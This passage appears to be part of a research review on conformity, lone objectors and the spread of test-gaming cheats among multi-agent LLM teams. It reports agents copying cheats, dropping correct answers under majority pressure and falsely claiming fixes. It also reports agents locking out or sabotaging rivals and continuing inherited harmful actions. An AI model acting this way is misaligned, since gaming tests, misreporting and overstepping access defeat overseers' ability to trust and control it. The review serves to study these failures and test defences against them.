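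The 9% figure is hard to explain as inference. A truthful ally gives the participant good evidence of having read the lines correctly, whereas someone who makes a worse mistake than the majority gives very little. If both help about equally, participants probably benefited mainly from no longer disagreeing alone. C's complaint might therefore help D even if D thought little of C's reasoning, but only if disagreeing alone affects agents as it does people.

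In another version, an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 participants made no errors. Once the ally switched, errors immediately rose to about the level of participants who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead. If agents react the same way, C would weaken its objection more by later submitting the cheat than by falling silent.

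These experiments show that an ally can help someone who already sees the right answer to give it. They don't show that an ally can change a group's mind, because the majority was following Asch's instructions. D can count the weekdays in March for itself, so it is in much the same position as Asch's participants. A has already submitted the cheat, and the experiments didn't test whether an ally helps persuade someone like A to withdraw it.

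### A minority that doesn't waver

In 1969, the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues reversed Asch's design to see whether a few people could influence a majority. Groups of six looked at blue slides, and two members who worked for the researchers called them green. When this pair was consistent, the others said "green" significantly more often than people in groups without one. A later test of colour discrimination suggested that the pair had also changed where participants drew the line between blue and green. The pair had almost no effect when it was inconsistent.

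The influence was real but small. Coggle's *Conformity When the Answer is Ambiguous and Minority Influence to the Majority* reports that participants agreed with the consistent pair on 8.42% of trials and with the inconsistent pair on about 1%. The pair was arguing for something plainly false, so a minority that is right might do better. But C is alone, and this experiment doesn't show that one person would have had the same effect as two. The committed minorities in the naming game had far more influence, but there the majority lost points for failing to match them.

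A dissenter can also help a group without persuading anyone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes the psychologist Charlan Nemeth's theory that hearing a minority view leads people to consider all the options, including ones that neither they nor the minority had proposed. In experiments by Nemeth and others, people who encountered dissent found more and better solutions. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a challenge to the majority frees people even when the challenger is wrong.

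### Facts that only one member knows

In Asch's experiments everyone could see the lines, but members of a working group usually know different things, and a lone objector may be the only one who knows the decisive fact. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups use such facts. Groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and each rival had four. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate.

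In other groups, each member read all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good points, with a different two for each member. Each group still had every fact among its members, but only 18% chose the best candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a **hidden profile** because no member can identify the best option without learning what the others know.

Discussion often made matters worse. When the information favoured one rival, support for that rival rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Across the experiment, 25 groups began with three members favouring one candidate and one favouring another, and the lone member's choice never won. The majority was probably right in some of these groups, so the figure doesn't measure how often groups ignore the truth. But all seven groups that found the best candidate despite the split information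 had at least two members who favoured that candidate from the start.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four then comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

However, sharing every fact isn't enough for people to find the best option. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading partial information and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. The participants still hardly ever found the best option. People accept facts that fit their preference at face value and examine the others more critically. Lack of effort alone doesn't explain the problem, because when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes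 paid participants for choosing the best option, groups still did worse than they would have done by guessing.

### When disagreement helps

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave groups of three a similar task, choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. Each member studied a partial set of facts and privately recorded a preference. The researchers then used these preferences to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed from the start.

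| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all preferred weaker candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row supports Nemeth's view that even mistaken dissent is useful. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed confirmed its choice without exchanging any facts.

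The 62% in the third row is much more encouraging for a lone objector than the 1985 results. These objectors could not prove their case from what they knew, but they kept the group talking about the best candidate until other members supplied the missing facts. However, the researchers could not assign this role at random. They had to use the few people who preferred the best candidate despite misleading information, and such people may have been unusually good judges.

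Stasser and Titus had also tried to create disagreement by giving two members facts that favoured one weaker candidate and two members facts that favoured the other, but it didn't help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most about a quarter of the 1985 groups began with the preferences the researchers had intended, so this was a poor test. Two pairs may also argue less productively than three individuals, or than one person against two.

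### Appointed objectors and silent ones

If disagreement helps, a group could appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others favour. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared appointed and sincere dissent. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three people whose arguments the researchers had scripted. Two agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and used the same arguments in both cases.

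According to *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), an earlier comparison of sincere dissenters and devil's advocates had found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held. The 2001 experiment measured the number and quality of solutions people came up with. A sincere dissenter produced better results than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate tested: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion nobody knew.

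Nemeth writes in Behavioral Scientist that one can't really argue with someone who is pretending. This explanation fits the advocate who rejected the assigned position, but not the one who believed it. Perhaps people stop listening for conviction once they know someone is performing an assigned task.

An appointed objector may still be better than none. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The advantage may be smaller when the facts are more thoroughly hidden.

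Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite research showing that members of organisations often keep dissenting views to themselves, because they worry about how others will judge them or feel pressure to conform. Those who speak up risk causing conflict and making the group less united. Some of Asch's participants took their disagreement with the majority as a sign of a general defect in themselves, which they felt they had to hide.

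### What agents may not share with people

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished between conforming to other people's expectations, for instance to win favour or avoid ridicule, and treating their answers as evidence. The first corresponds closely to the norm view and the second to the inference view. An agent has no friendships or career to lose, so it may lack the fear of exclusion that makes people conform or keep quiet.

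Agents won't necessarily object more freely than people, even if they don't fear exclusion. Franzen and Mader found no convincing link between a person's need for approval and how much they conformed, so fear of exclusion may explain less of human conformity than it seems to. Agents may also have learned to conform from human writing without having that fear.

The human experiments suggest that an objection is more likely to succeed if it comes early, is sincere, offers evidence, and persists. These conditions depend on human motives to different degrees.

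The evidence that timing matters is the weakest, because none of these experiments varied when the objection arrived. In the pilot experiment, members disagreed before the discussion began. Asch noticed that participants who went along with the majority at first rarely stopped later, perhaps because people who have taken a position in public may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A newly started agent has no earlier position to defend, and cascade theory predicts that even a late objection can break a long herd. But delay could still matter, because by the time C objects, other agents may have written code that depends on A's extra line.

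Sincerity matters partly because a sincere objection can be evidence that the code is flawed. An agent that must object to every submission will object whether the code is sound or flawed, so its objection alone should not change the mind of any careful reasoner, with or without human motives. This can't explain why the advocate who believed the assigned position did worse than a sincere dissenter. That difference seems to come from how people react to somebody playing a part, and agents may react differently.

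Of the ways a lone objector can persuade a group, presenting evidence depends least on human motives. If C lists the 22 weekdays in March, D can check the list whatever it thinks of C. Objectors in the hidden-profile experiments rarely had such conclusive evidence, which is one reason to expect C to do better than they did. The tendency to examine unwelcome facts more critically is a greater obstacle to persuasion by evidence than fear is, and agents could have it too.

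Repetition probably persuades people because continuing to disagree with everyone is unpleasant, so a person who holds out under pressure is presumably quite sure. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists confidence and resistance to pressure, alongside consistency, as things that make a minority influential. An agent can post the same warning fifty times with almost no effort, so its persistence is much weaker evidence of confidence. It may still need to repeat itself, because its teammates often fail to read their messages and an agent that joins later may never see the first warning.

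## What happens when one AI agent objects

Vaid tested warnings much like C's complaint about the March test. Agents running gpt-5.6-luna could see a teammate's cheat in the record. In some conditions, an honest teammate had also objected, usually in a chat message that identified the faulty test and the rule. The table shows how many agents went on to cheat.

| What the agents could see | No objection | One objection |
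|---|---|---|
| A cheat without a label; warning in the chat | 54 of 84 (64%) | 18 of 84 (21%) |
| Work by six teammates, one of them a cheater, without labels | 61 of 80 (76%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| A cheat labelled accepted; note in the record | 81 of 84 (96%) | 78 of 84 (93%) |

In the experiment with six teammates, a second warning left only 2 of 80 agents cheating. When the cheater posted a message recommending its own approach, 53 of 84 cheated, about the same number as with no message, so the agents weren't simply doing whatever the chat advised.

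The agents that read these warnings had not yet submitted anything, so the experiments show that an objection can stop newcomers from copying a cheat. They can't show whether A would withdraw its extra line after reading C's message, because the original cheater was only a planted entry in the record.

### When the system has already accepted the cheat

In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after reading a chat warning about an unlabelled cheat. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Vaid concludes that a warning works before the system accepts a cheat but largely fails afterwards.

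The warning about the accepted cheat did have a substantial effect, though a smaller one than the label. Vaid estimates that the warning cut the odds of cheating to about a seventh. In similar experiments without a warning, about 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, which is odds of 24 to 1. A seventh of that is about 3.4 to 1, so more than three quarters of agents would still cheat.

The teammate's disapproval may have had little effect beyond that of the facts in the warning. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted but also described the test as faulty, 81% of gpt-5.6-luna agents copied the cheat, almost the same share as after a teammate's warning. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

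An honest agent's note in the record, explaining why it had aborted, had almost no effect. The note appeared above the agent's code, where an agent looking for a working solution could easily miss it. But its position may not be the only reason, because the cheat in that record was an accepted one, and most agents still cheat in that situation even after a chat warning. The agent also only explained why it gave up, which is not quite the same as telling others to stop.

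In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when the honest agents gave warnings and 30% when they stayed silent. This does not test a lone objector, because Vaid planted 64 honest agents in each network. If they were spread evenly, an agent with six neighbours had one or two honest ones. The silent honest agents may even have encouraged cheating, since agents cheat more after seeing honest attempts fail, and there were no warnings to explain why those attempts failed.

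### Whether a correct minority persuades or gives way

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This shows what happens to an agent that is right but outnumbered by agents that have already taken a position.

An agent that disagrees with the majority often switches to the majority's answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports standard debates between agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On school mathematics problems, agents with the right answer joined a wrong majority 43.3% of the time. On three other sets of questions, the rate ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Agents with a wrong answer joined a right majority more often, in 65–79% of cases, so they weren't following majorities blindly.

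Agents in the majority also change their answers, though less often. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) had small teams of agents solve puzzles about which characters tell the truth and which lie. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of cases with the best model and 3.6% with the worst. These reversals were rare, but they contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

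An agent that changes its answer may not have been persuaded by an argument. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether programs were correct. After one round in which they saw one another's verdicts and short extracts of reasoning, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. Of the judges that changed their verdict, 96.3% moved towards the majority they had seen. Accuracy hardly changed, but disagreement no longer showed where the panel might be wrong. At first, at least one judge dissented on two thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round none did. One judge had correctly found a bug, then dropped its objection because most of the other reviewers had approved the code.

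Peer pressure explains only part of this agreement. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as in the full debate. An objector may therefore abandon a sound objection just because somebody asks it to reconsider. The experiment leaves out many of the most contested programs, because Shu had to drop any program for which a judge gave an unreadable reply.

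Agents that give in may retain the knowledge behind their first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Each agent first answered alone, then saw three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of agents gave in. In three of the four models, the internal activity of agents that gave in still clearly represented the original middle step (Spain in this example). A unanimous vote can therefore overstate how far agents agree, although this result doesn't show that they privately believed their first answer.

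### Whether an ally helps

An objector might also help a teammate keep a right answer, as Asch found with people, but the evidence for agents conflicts. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models against scripted peers. Models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers to broad-knowledge questions when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, and 15.3% when one peer dissented with the correct answer. On factual-recall questions, the dissenter reduced the figure from 71.0% to 54.9%.

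Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found no such benefit in 12 open models. They told each model that it belonged to a group, such as AI assistants, its own model family or an arbitrary "Group Blue". When a majority from the model's own group gave a wrong answer, the model adopted it 16.7% of the time without an ally and 16.4% with a correct ally from the same group. A correct ally from a different group raised the rate to 21.4%. When the models reasoned before answering, they conformed less, and the ally from a different group no longer increased conformity. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so it is hard to say which of these explains the disagreement.

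Newer models still conform, but mainly towards answers they find plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill a blank in a sentence. They then told the models that ten others had all chosen a particular word. If the model already used that word sometimes, it chose it 49 percentage points more often than before. If the word would have given the sentence a very different meaning, the models became no more likely to choose it. An objector is therefore likely to have the most trouble with a group whose mistake looks reasonable.

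### When only one agent knows

Vaid's agents could confirm a warning by reading the test. Objecting is harder when no other agent has the evidence. Anthropic tested this with hidden profiles, in which the facts that all the agents knew favoured the wrong one of two options, such as two properties to buy. Groups of four agents discussed the choice and then voted.

In 400 trials per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents and 17–36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the difficulty came from the discussion. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would choose the better option 31% of the time. The best of the other models did only a little better than chance, and the worst did considerably worse. Stasser and Titus's student groups did similarly,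 choosing correctly 18% of the time.

These votes alone don't show whether the agent with the decisive fact kept quiet, mentioned it and gave up, or argued for it without success. In other settings, agents may stay silent because they haven't noticed anything wrong. *Even More Deception* (2026) studied agents playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, where some of the agents secretly had different goals. The honest players mostly failed to identify these agents, even when the researchers regularly asked whether anyone might be pursuing other goals.

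### Why heeding objectors means heeding liars

Instructing agents to take lone dissenters more seriously can be risky, because a dissenter may be lying. Anthropic tested how agents handle a lying source by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had told the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

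Suppose D receives 100 objections, 80 true and 20 false, and can't check any of them. If it acts on 30% of them, it acts on 24 true objections and 6 false ones. If a new instruction raises that share to 90%, it acts on 72 true objections and 18 false ones. Because D can't tell them apart, it acts on three times as many lies and mistakes as well as three times as much good advice. But if D can check each objection and judges 90% correctly, it acts on 72 true objections and only 2 false ones.

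Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off by recording how often models kept a right answer when their peers were wrong, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when their peers were right. On broad-knowledge questions, the most effective of the earlier prompts they tested, which asked models to reflect, raised the rate of keeping right answers by 7.9 points but lowered the rate of correcting wrong ones by 15.3. Even a prompt to decide purely on the merits made models less likely to follow their peers, whether those peers were right or wrong. The exception was step-by-step reasoning on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer for itself. It raised the first rate by 7.2 points and the second by 9.6.

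An agent that judges claims better can resist more lies and also accept more true objections, so the trade-off is not fixed. Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests. Agents can also compare sources. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), two attackers praised each other and spread false criticism of honest agents. The more capable models cross-checked the public reports and discounted the false ones. This works only if someone else has reported on the same events, so it can't confirm a lone witness's objection.

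### Agents whose job is to object

Developers can also assign agents to look for errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested two such roles. The Challenger role, added to every agent's instructions, lets each agent dispute what the others send it. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects mistakes. A team of three agents solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems, but only 43.3% when its coder had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Challengers raised this to 70.7%, an Inspector to 74.4%, and both together to 75.0%.

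The recovery was almost complete, although the models are now old. But the other agents had no reason to keep the errors, whereas a cheat helps an agent pass the test. Vaid's reviewer rejected almost every cheat, and a third of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. The Inspector could also rewrite a message before it reached anyone, which goes beyond objecting.

Even a correct objection can fail if the reply is misleading. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent reported a bug. The coder claimed in a comment to have corrected the faulty line but returned it unchanged, and the first agent approved the code.

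The content of the objection matters too. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, placed a misaligned agent in teams of four playing a cooperative cooking game. Over 720 games, how well a team coped depended more on whether a single message identified both the agent at fault and what it was doing wrong than on whether the team noticed the problem. C's complaint does this by mentioning A's extra line and explaining why the line breaks the rule.

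### When an objection turns into force

An agent that can edit files or close accounts can act on an objection as well as state it. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. They worked on the same live system, at first with no information about one another, so each agent's progress undid the work of the other two.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. One agent running Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access. It recognised that this could harm real colleagues, but weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

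Across 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. The 98% includes some runs in which an agent first won by force and only later restored the others' access. Agents that made peace had realised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They often apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

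Agents that reach a truce can still fail to do what people asked. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent assigned to use Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the agents that lost abandoned their users' instructions.

None of these agents was objecting to wrongdoing, but an objector with the same powers could start a similar fight. Suppose C deletes A's extra line, A restores it, and C then locks A out of the repository. C would be right about March, but an agent that had misread the calendar could do the same just as confidently. If a mistaken objector can only send messages, its teammates can at least check the claim before anything changes.

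### How agents compare with people

Timing, sincerity, evidence and persistence seem to help an objector in human groups. Of these, evidence has the best support for agents, provided the recipient can check it. Reasons alone have less effect. When Hussain and Nielbo's scripted peers gave a one-line reason for a wrong answer, models adopted it only about two points more often on broad-knowledge questions. When the peers expressed certainty instead, models adopted it less often. Confidence, which helps a human minority, may therefore make an agent less convincing.

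Warning early probably helps too, but none of these experiments varied the timing of a warning alone. Vaid changed the label on the cheat, and the warning was already there when each agent arrived. Ni and Zou offer indirect evidence that agents become committed to their earlier answers. One model gave in to its peers on 8% of questions when it could see its own first answer, and on 89% when the researchers hid it. An agent that has already cheated might likewise stick with its choice, so C would do better to warn its teammates before they submit anything.

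Vaid's second warning reduced the number of agents cheating from 12 to 2, which suggests that persistence helps. However, the experiment did not compare a repeated message with a message from a second objector. People treat these very differently, and agents may too.

The objector's sincerity seems to matter least. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), human devil's advocates struggle to argue for views they don't hold, which makes them less persuasive. Language models may not have this difficulty. Huang and colleagues' Challengers improved others' work even though they had been told to question it.

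But Hussain and Nielbo found that a dissenter with a different wrong answer barely helped models resist the majority, whereas in Asch's experiments even a badly wrong dissenter freed participants from it. People may not differ from agents as much as this suggests. They cite a 1969 study by Vernon Allen and John Levine, in which a partner who shared the participant's view reduced conformity on every kind of question, but a more extreme dissenter did so only on some.

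### When an objection is a useful check

An objection is most useful when other agents can easily check it and it reaches them before the system has endorsed the wrong choice. C's message is easy to check, since anyone can count the weekdays in March, but it arrives after the record shows A's entry as accepted. Based on Vaid's figures, C should expect to dissuade some of its teammates but not most, at least if they run on a model that copies as readily as gpt-5.6-luna.

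An objection is a poor check when it rests only on the objector's word. A dissenting minority is often wrong, and siding with it can do more harm than good. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined when a minority should overrule the majority in a debate. Shu reports that when a model read the entire debate and could overturn the result, only 42.7% of its overturns were correct. Objections also do not catch an error that every agent shares, because no agent objects.

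None of these experiments followed a single honest agent trying to stop a live team that was already cheating. Researchers could run teams like the payroll team until an agent objects without prompting, then make two copies of the team at that moment and deliver the message to only one. Comparing many pairs would show whether an objection only protects newcomers or also persuades earlier cheaters to withdraw their work. Delaying the message in some teams and removing the acceptance label in others would separate the effect of lateness from that of approval.

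The experiment also needs false alarms. Vaid's warnings were always true, so the fall from 54 cheats to 18 doesn't show how carefully the agents checked them. In some teams, the test should be sound and a planted agent should insist that it is faulty. If the other agents then abandon honest work as readily as Vaid's agents abandoned cheating, they are trusting anyone who raises an alarm, and a liar could stop the team's honest work as easily as C could correct its cheating.

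## Whether to change the agents, the record or the contact between them

Warnings often come too late to stop a cheat, so a team needs other ways to keep it from spreading. Developers can train or instruct agents to resist bad examples, change what the shared record shows, or limit which agents see one another's work. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most, partly because they have studied different kinds of spread.

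*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, 2026) compares unsafe behaviour to an epidemic. An agent with a clean context is susceptible. It becomes exposed when it reads unsafe work, and infected if it continues that work. It recovers when it returns to its authorised task or when somebody stops it. The first agent can become infected without contact, by coming up with a forbidden shortcut itself. All these changes happen in the agent's context, so recovery gives no lasting immunity.

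### When one cheat leads to more than one

In this account, spread depends on how many agents see each infected agent's work and how likely each reader is to copy the behavior. Suppose one agent cheats, six agents read each agent's work, and 30% of readers copy a cheat. Each cheat then leads to 1.8 new ones on average, and the fifth round of copying alone adds about 19. If only 12% of readers copy, each cheat leads to 0.72 new ones on average, and the total, including the first, is about 3.6. With six readers per agent, each round of copying is larger on average than the last only if more than one reader in six copies.

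These rates for the chance of copying after one contact are invented. The same percentages appeared in Vaid's networks as shares of all agents.

The formula explains why Wu and colleagues don't want developers to rely on preventing first cases. If one decision in a thousand goes wrong, a thousand independent decisions will produce at least one case 63% of the time. Halving the error rate lowers this to 39% but doesn't change how far a case spreads.

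The analogy with disease fails in several ways. Agents that share neighbours will often show a cheat to someone who has already seen it, so the formula overestimates real growth. A cheat in a file can also reach new readers long after its author has stopped running, so correcting the author doesn't end the exposure. And copies of one model that face the same faulty test may all cheat without any contact, much as diners can all get food poisoning from the same restaurant.

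Agents are also more likely to copy a cheat when they see more examples of it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the open model Qwen3-235B copied a trick 9% of the time after three examples and 41% after ten. If each example had the same independent chance of being copied, the rate after ten would have been only about 28%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 52% to 85%, slightly less than independent chances would predict, so the effect of extra examples varies between models. Where that effect is greater than independent chances would predict, a cheat that would die out if one agent started it could spread if several started it independently.

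### Changing the agents

Wu and colleagues tested whether agents that behave well on normal tasks also refuse to continue unsafe work begun by others. They built 20 simulated jobs, such as approving a software release or handling a refund, in which one action broke a stated policy. A model with weakened safeguards started each job with a harmful aim and stopped just before the forbidden action. The researchers then gave the history of its work to another model with the message "Continue", and a protected log recorded whether the second model took the forbidden action. For comparison, they gave each model a legitimate version of the job and a direct request to do the harmful thing.

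| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The gap between the first and last columns exaggerates the influence of another agent's work, because the inherited history included the harmful request. Comparing the last two columns is fairer. Inheriting the work added almost nothing to the rate of harm for Qwen, which obeyed most harmful requests anyway, but added 30 to 45 percentage points for the others. Each figure comes from 20 jobs, each run once, and zero harm in 20 normal jobs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

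Much of the influence may come from the unfinished action in the history. When the researchers cut the history short, DeepSeek never took the forbidden action. GLM-5.3 Flash took it in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened history still included a complete command to a tool, and in none of the other 38. A sensible precaution would be to remove pending actions from handovers, or to make the new agent check that it has permission before carrying them out. But DeepSeek didn't finish any of the shortened jobs safely. It ran out of time or left them unresolved, so the fact that it did no harm is poor evidence that it recovered.

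Wu and colleagues propose training agents on misleading plans and half-finished unsafe work from other agents. Nobody has tested this on their benchmark. To show that it works, developers would need to compare the same model before and after training, on histories from sources that were not in the training data. They should also check that the trained model still continues legitimate work, because an agent could avoid unsafe work by distrusting every handover, which would make it useless in a team.

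A simple instruction may be enough to limit how some ideas spread among agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that prompt agents to pass them on. They tested benign ideas, such as a love of whales, and harmful ones, such as AI supremacy, among six agents that shared a coding project and along chains of agents that met briefly. Harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's starting instructions made it almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop versions that could overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded agents that had adopted an idea to delete it from their files. The researchers conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk.

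The same success is unlikely against cheating. Vaid's agents already had instructions that forbade the cheat, and a header describing the record as informational barely helped. A mind virus is easy to recognise as suspicious once someone has described the pattern, because it involves spreading a message unrelated to the agent's job, whereas an accepted cheat looks like a solution to the agent's own problem. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) even reports that repeating the system prompt often worsened agents' drift towards antisocial behaviour in games, while reinforcing the model's existing traits reduced it.

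A fair test would be to tell some agents in Vaid's experiments, before they start, that accepted work may break the rules and that its acceptance doesn't permit them to do the same. If the warning works as well as it did against mind viruses, cheating should fall to roughly the level among agents with an empty record.

### Planting a good example

Developers might not have to change every agent. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a small open model to argue for cooperation and placed it in teams with unmodified copies of the same model. Each team of five repeatedly discussed whether to cooperate with another team or betray it, then voted. The teams did best overall if both cooperated, but each could gain by betraying the other. One trained agent raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%, and cooperation reached 95.6% in teams made up entirely of trained agents.

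Most of the effect came from what the seed said. When it could announce its vote but not give reasons, cooperation was 38%. Some of the effect remained after the seed was removed. In teams that had become highly cooperative with one seed, replacing it with an ordinary agent reduced cooperation from 92.6% to 64.3%. However, the new team could still see the previous round's result, so its members may have been following precedent without having been persuaded.

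In a smaller set of runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. Special training may not be essential, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had more influence than the seed when the researchers instructed Gemini to promote cooperation.

An agent trained to argue for betrayal was just as effective. Placed among Llama agents, it cut cooperation from 62% to 13%. So a team that becomes more open to persuasion also becomes easier for a bad agent to lead astray. Anthropic found the same problem with objectors and liars.

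For the payroll team, a seed would be a more persuasive version of C. Its job would be harder than in the game, because honest work on the March task earns only a rejection, while cooperation in the game can raise the whole team's score. Researchers could place a trained objector among agents that can see an accepted cheat and compare its effect with that of Vaid's plain warning. To see whether any benefit lasts, they should then move the other agents to a new task with no record of the first.

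### Changing the record

Agents that copy from a record can copy only what it contains, so changing the record can affect all of them at once, whatever models they run on. Some of the four main proposals have been tested much more than others.

| Change to the record | Tested against the spread of cheating? |
|---|---|
| Label work accepted only after it passes hidden tests | No |
| Reverse an acceptance after an audit | Yes: copying fell from 96% to 68% |
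| Remove rejected cheats | No |
| Have agents make a first attempt before they see others' work | No, only in discussions of ordinary questions |

Vaid recommends the first change because agents can't write special cases for tests they haven't seen. The closest evidence comes from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which reports that hiding the tests from agents working alone cut successful cheating to almost zero but also made them worse at ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance but didn't stop them from writing special cases. Vaid's proposal might avoid the drop in performance, since agents could keep the visible tests and the hidden ones would be used only to determine the label.

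On the March task, a hidden test that expects 22 weekdays would reject A's entry and pass B's. But if work must also pass the visible tests, the program will reject both entries. Honest failures will then accumulate in the record, and Vaid found that agents cheat more after seeing them. It would be better for a person to inspect both sets of tests when they conflict. To test the proposal, researchers could use visible tests to label the work of some live teams and hidden tests to label the work of others, then compare how often later agents cheat. Some hidden tests should contain mistakes, as they would in practice.

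Reversing an acceptance has the best evidence of helping, but most agents still copied the cheat. Vaid also suggests letting honest agents reverse acceptances themselves. Whether that helps depends on how often those agents judge work correctly, so a trial should include agents that mistakenly try to reverse sound work. It should also follow agents that copied the cheat before the reversal, because a correction that reaches only newcomers would leave the earlier copies in place.

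There is a good theoretical case for removing rejected cheats. In Hu and colleagues' chains, agents saw only submissions that had passed, so they never saw rejected cheats. A reviewer that passes a fraction *a* of cheats and a fraction *b* of honest solutions multiplies R, the growth factor in their formula, by *a*/*b*. If R is 2, a reviewer that passes 10% of cheats and 80% of honest solutions lowers it to 0.25, and the cheat dies out. The honest fraction matters because even the reviewers that blocked nearly every cheat in Hu and colleagues' study rejected some honest solutions.

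Vaid's reviewer was just as strict, but the cheats it rejected stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Removing them might therefore stop other agents from copying them, though agents could still reinvent them, and people would need a copy elsewhere to investigate what went wrong. Researchers could show agents one of three records: one with the rejected cheat, one without it, and one with only a short note that a submission broke the rule. The third might work best because it keeps the warning but omits the method.

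How often agents pass on bad advice also depends on where they save it. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, an infected agent passed the idea on in 55% of cases if it had saved it in a file that loads automatically at the start of each session, and in 17% if it had saved it elsewhere. Teams might therefore require a person to approve changes to standing instructions while letting agents write freely in ordinary notes.

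Agents that make their first attempts independently preserve evidence that copying would hide. If A, B, C and D each wrote a function before opening the record, most of the drafts might give 22 weekdays for March, and their agreement would suggest that the test was faulty. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) suggests that having every agent write a first draft, with little communication, lets ideas develop separately and seems to improve performance.

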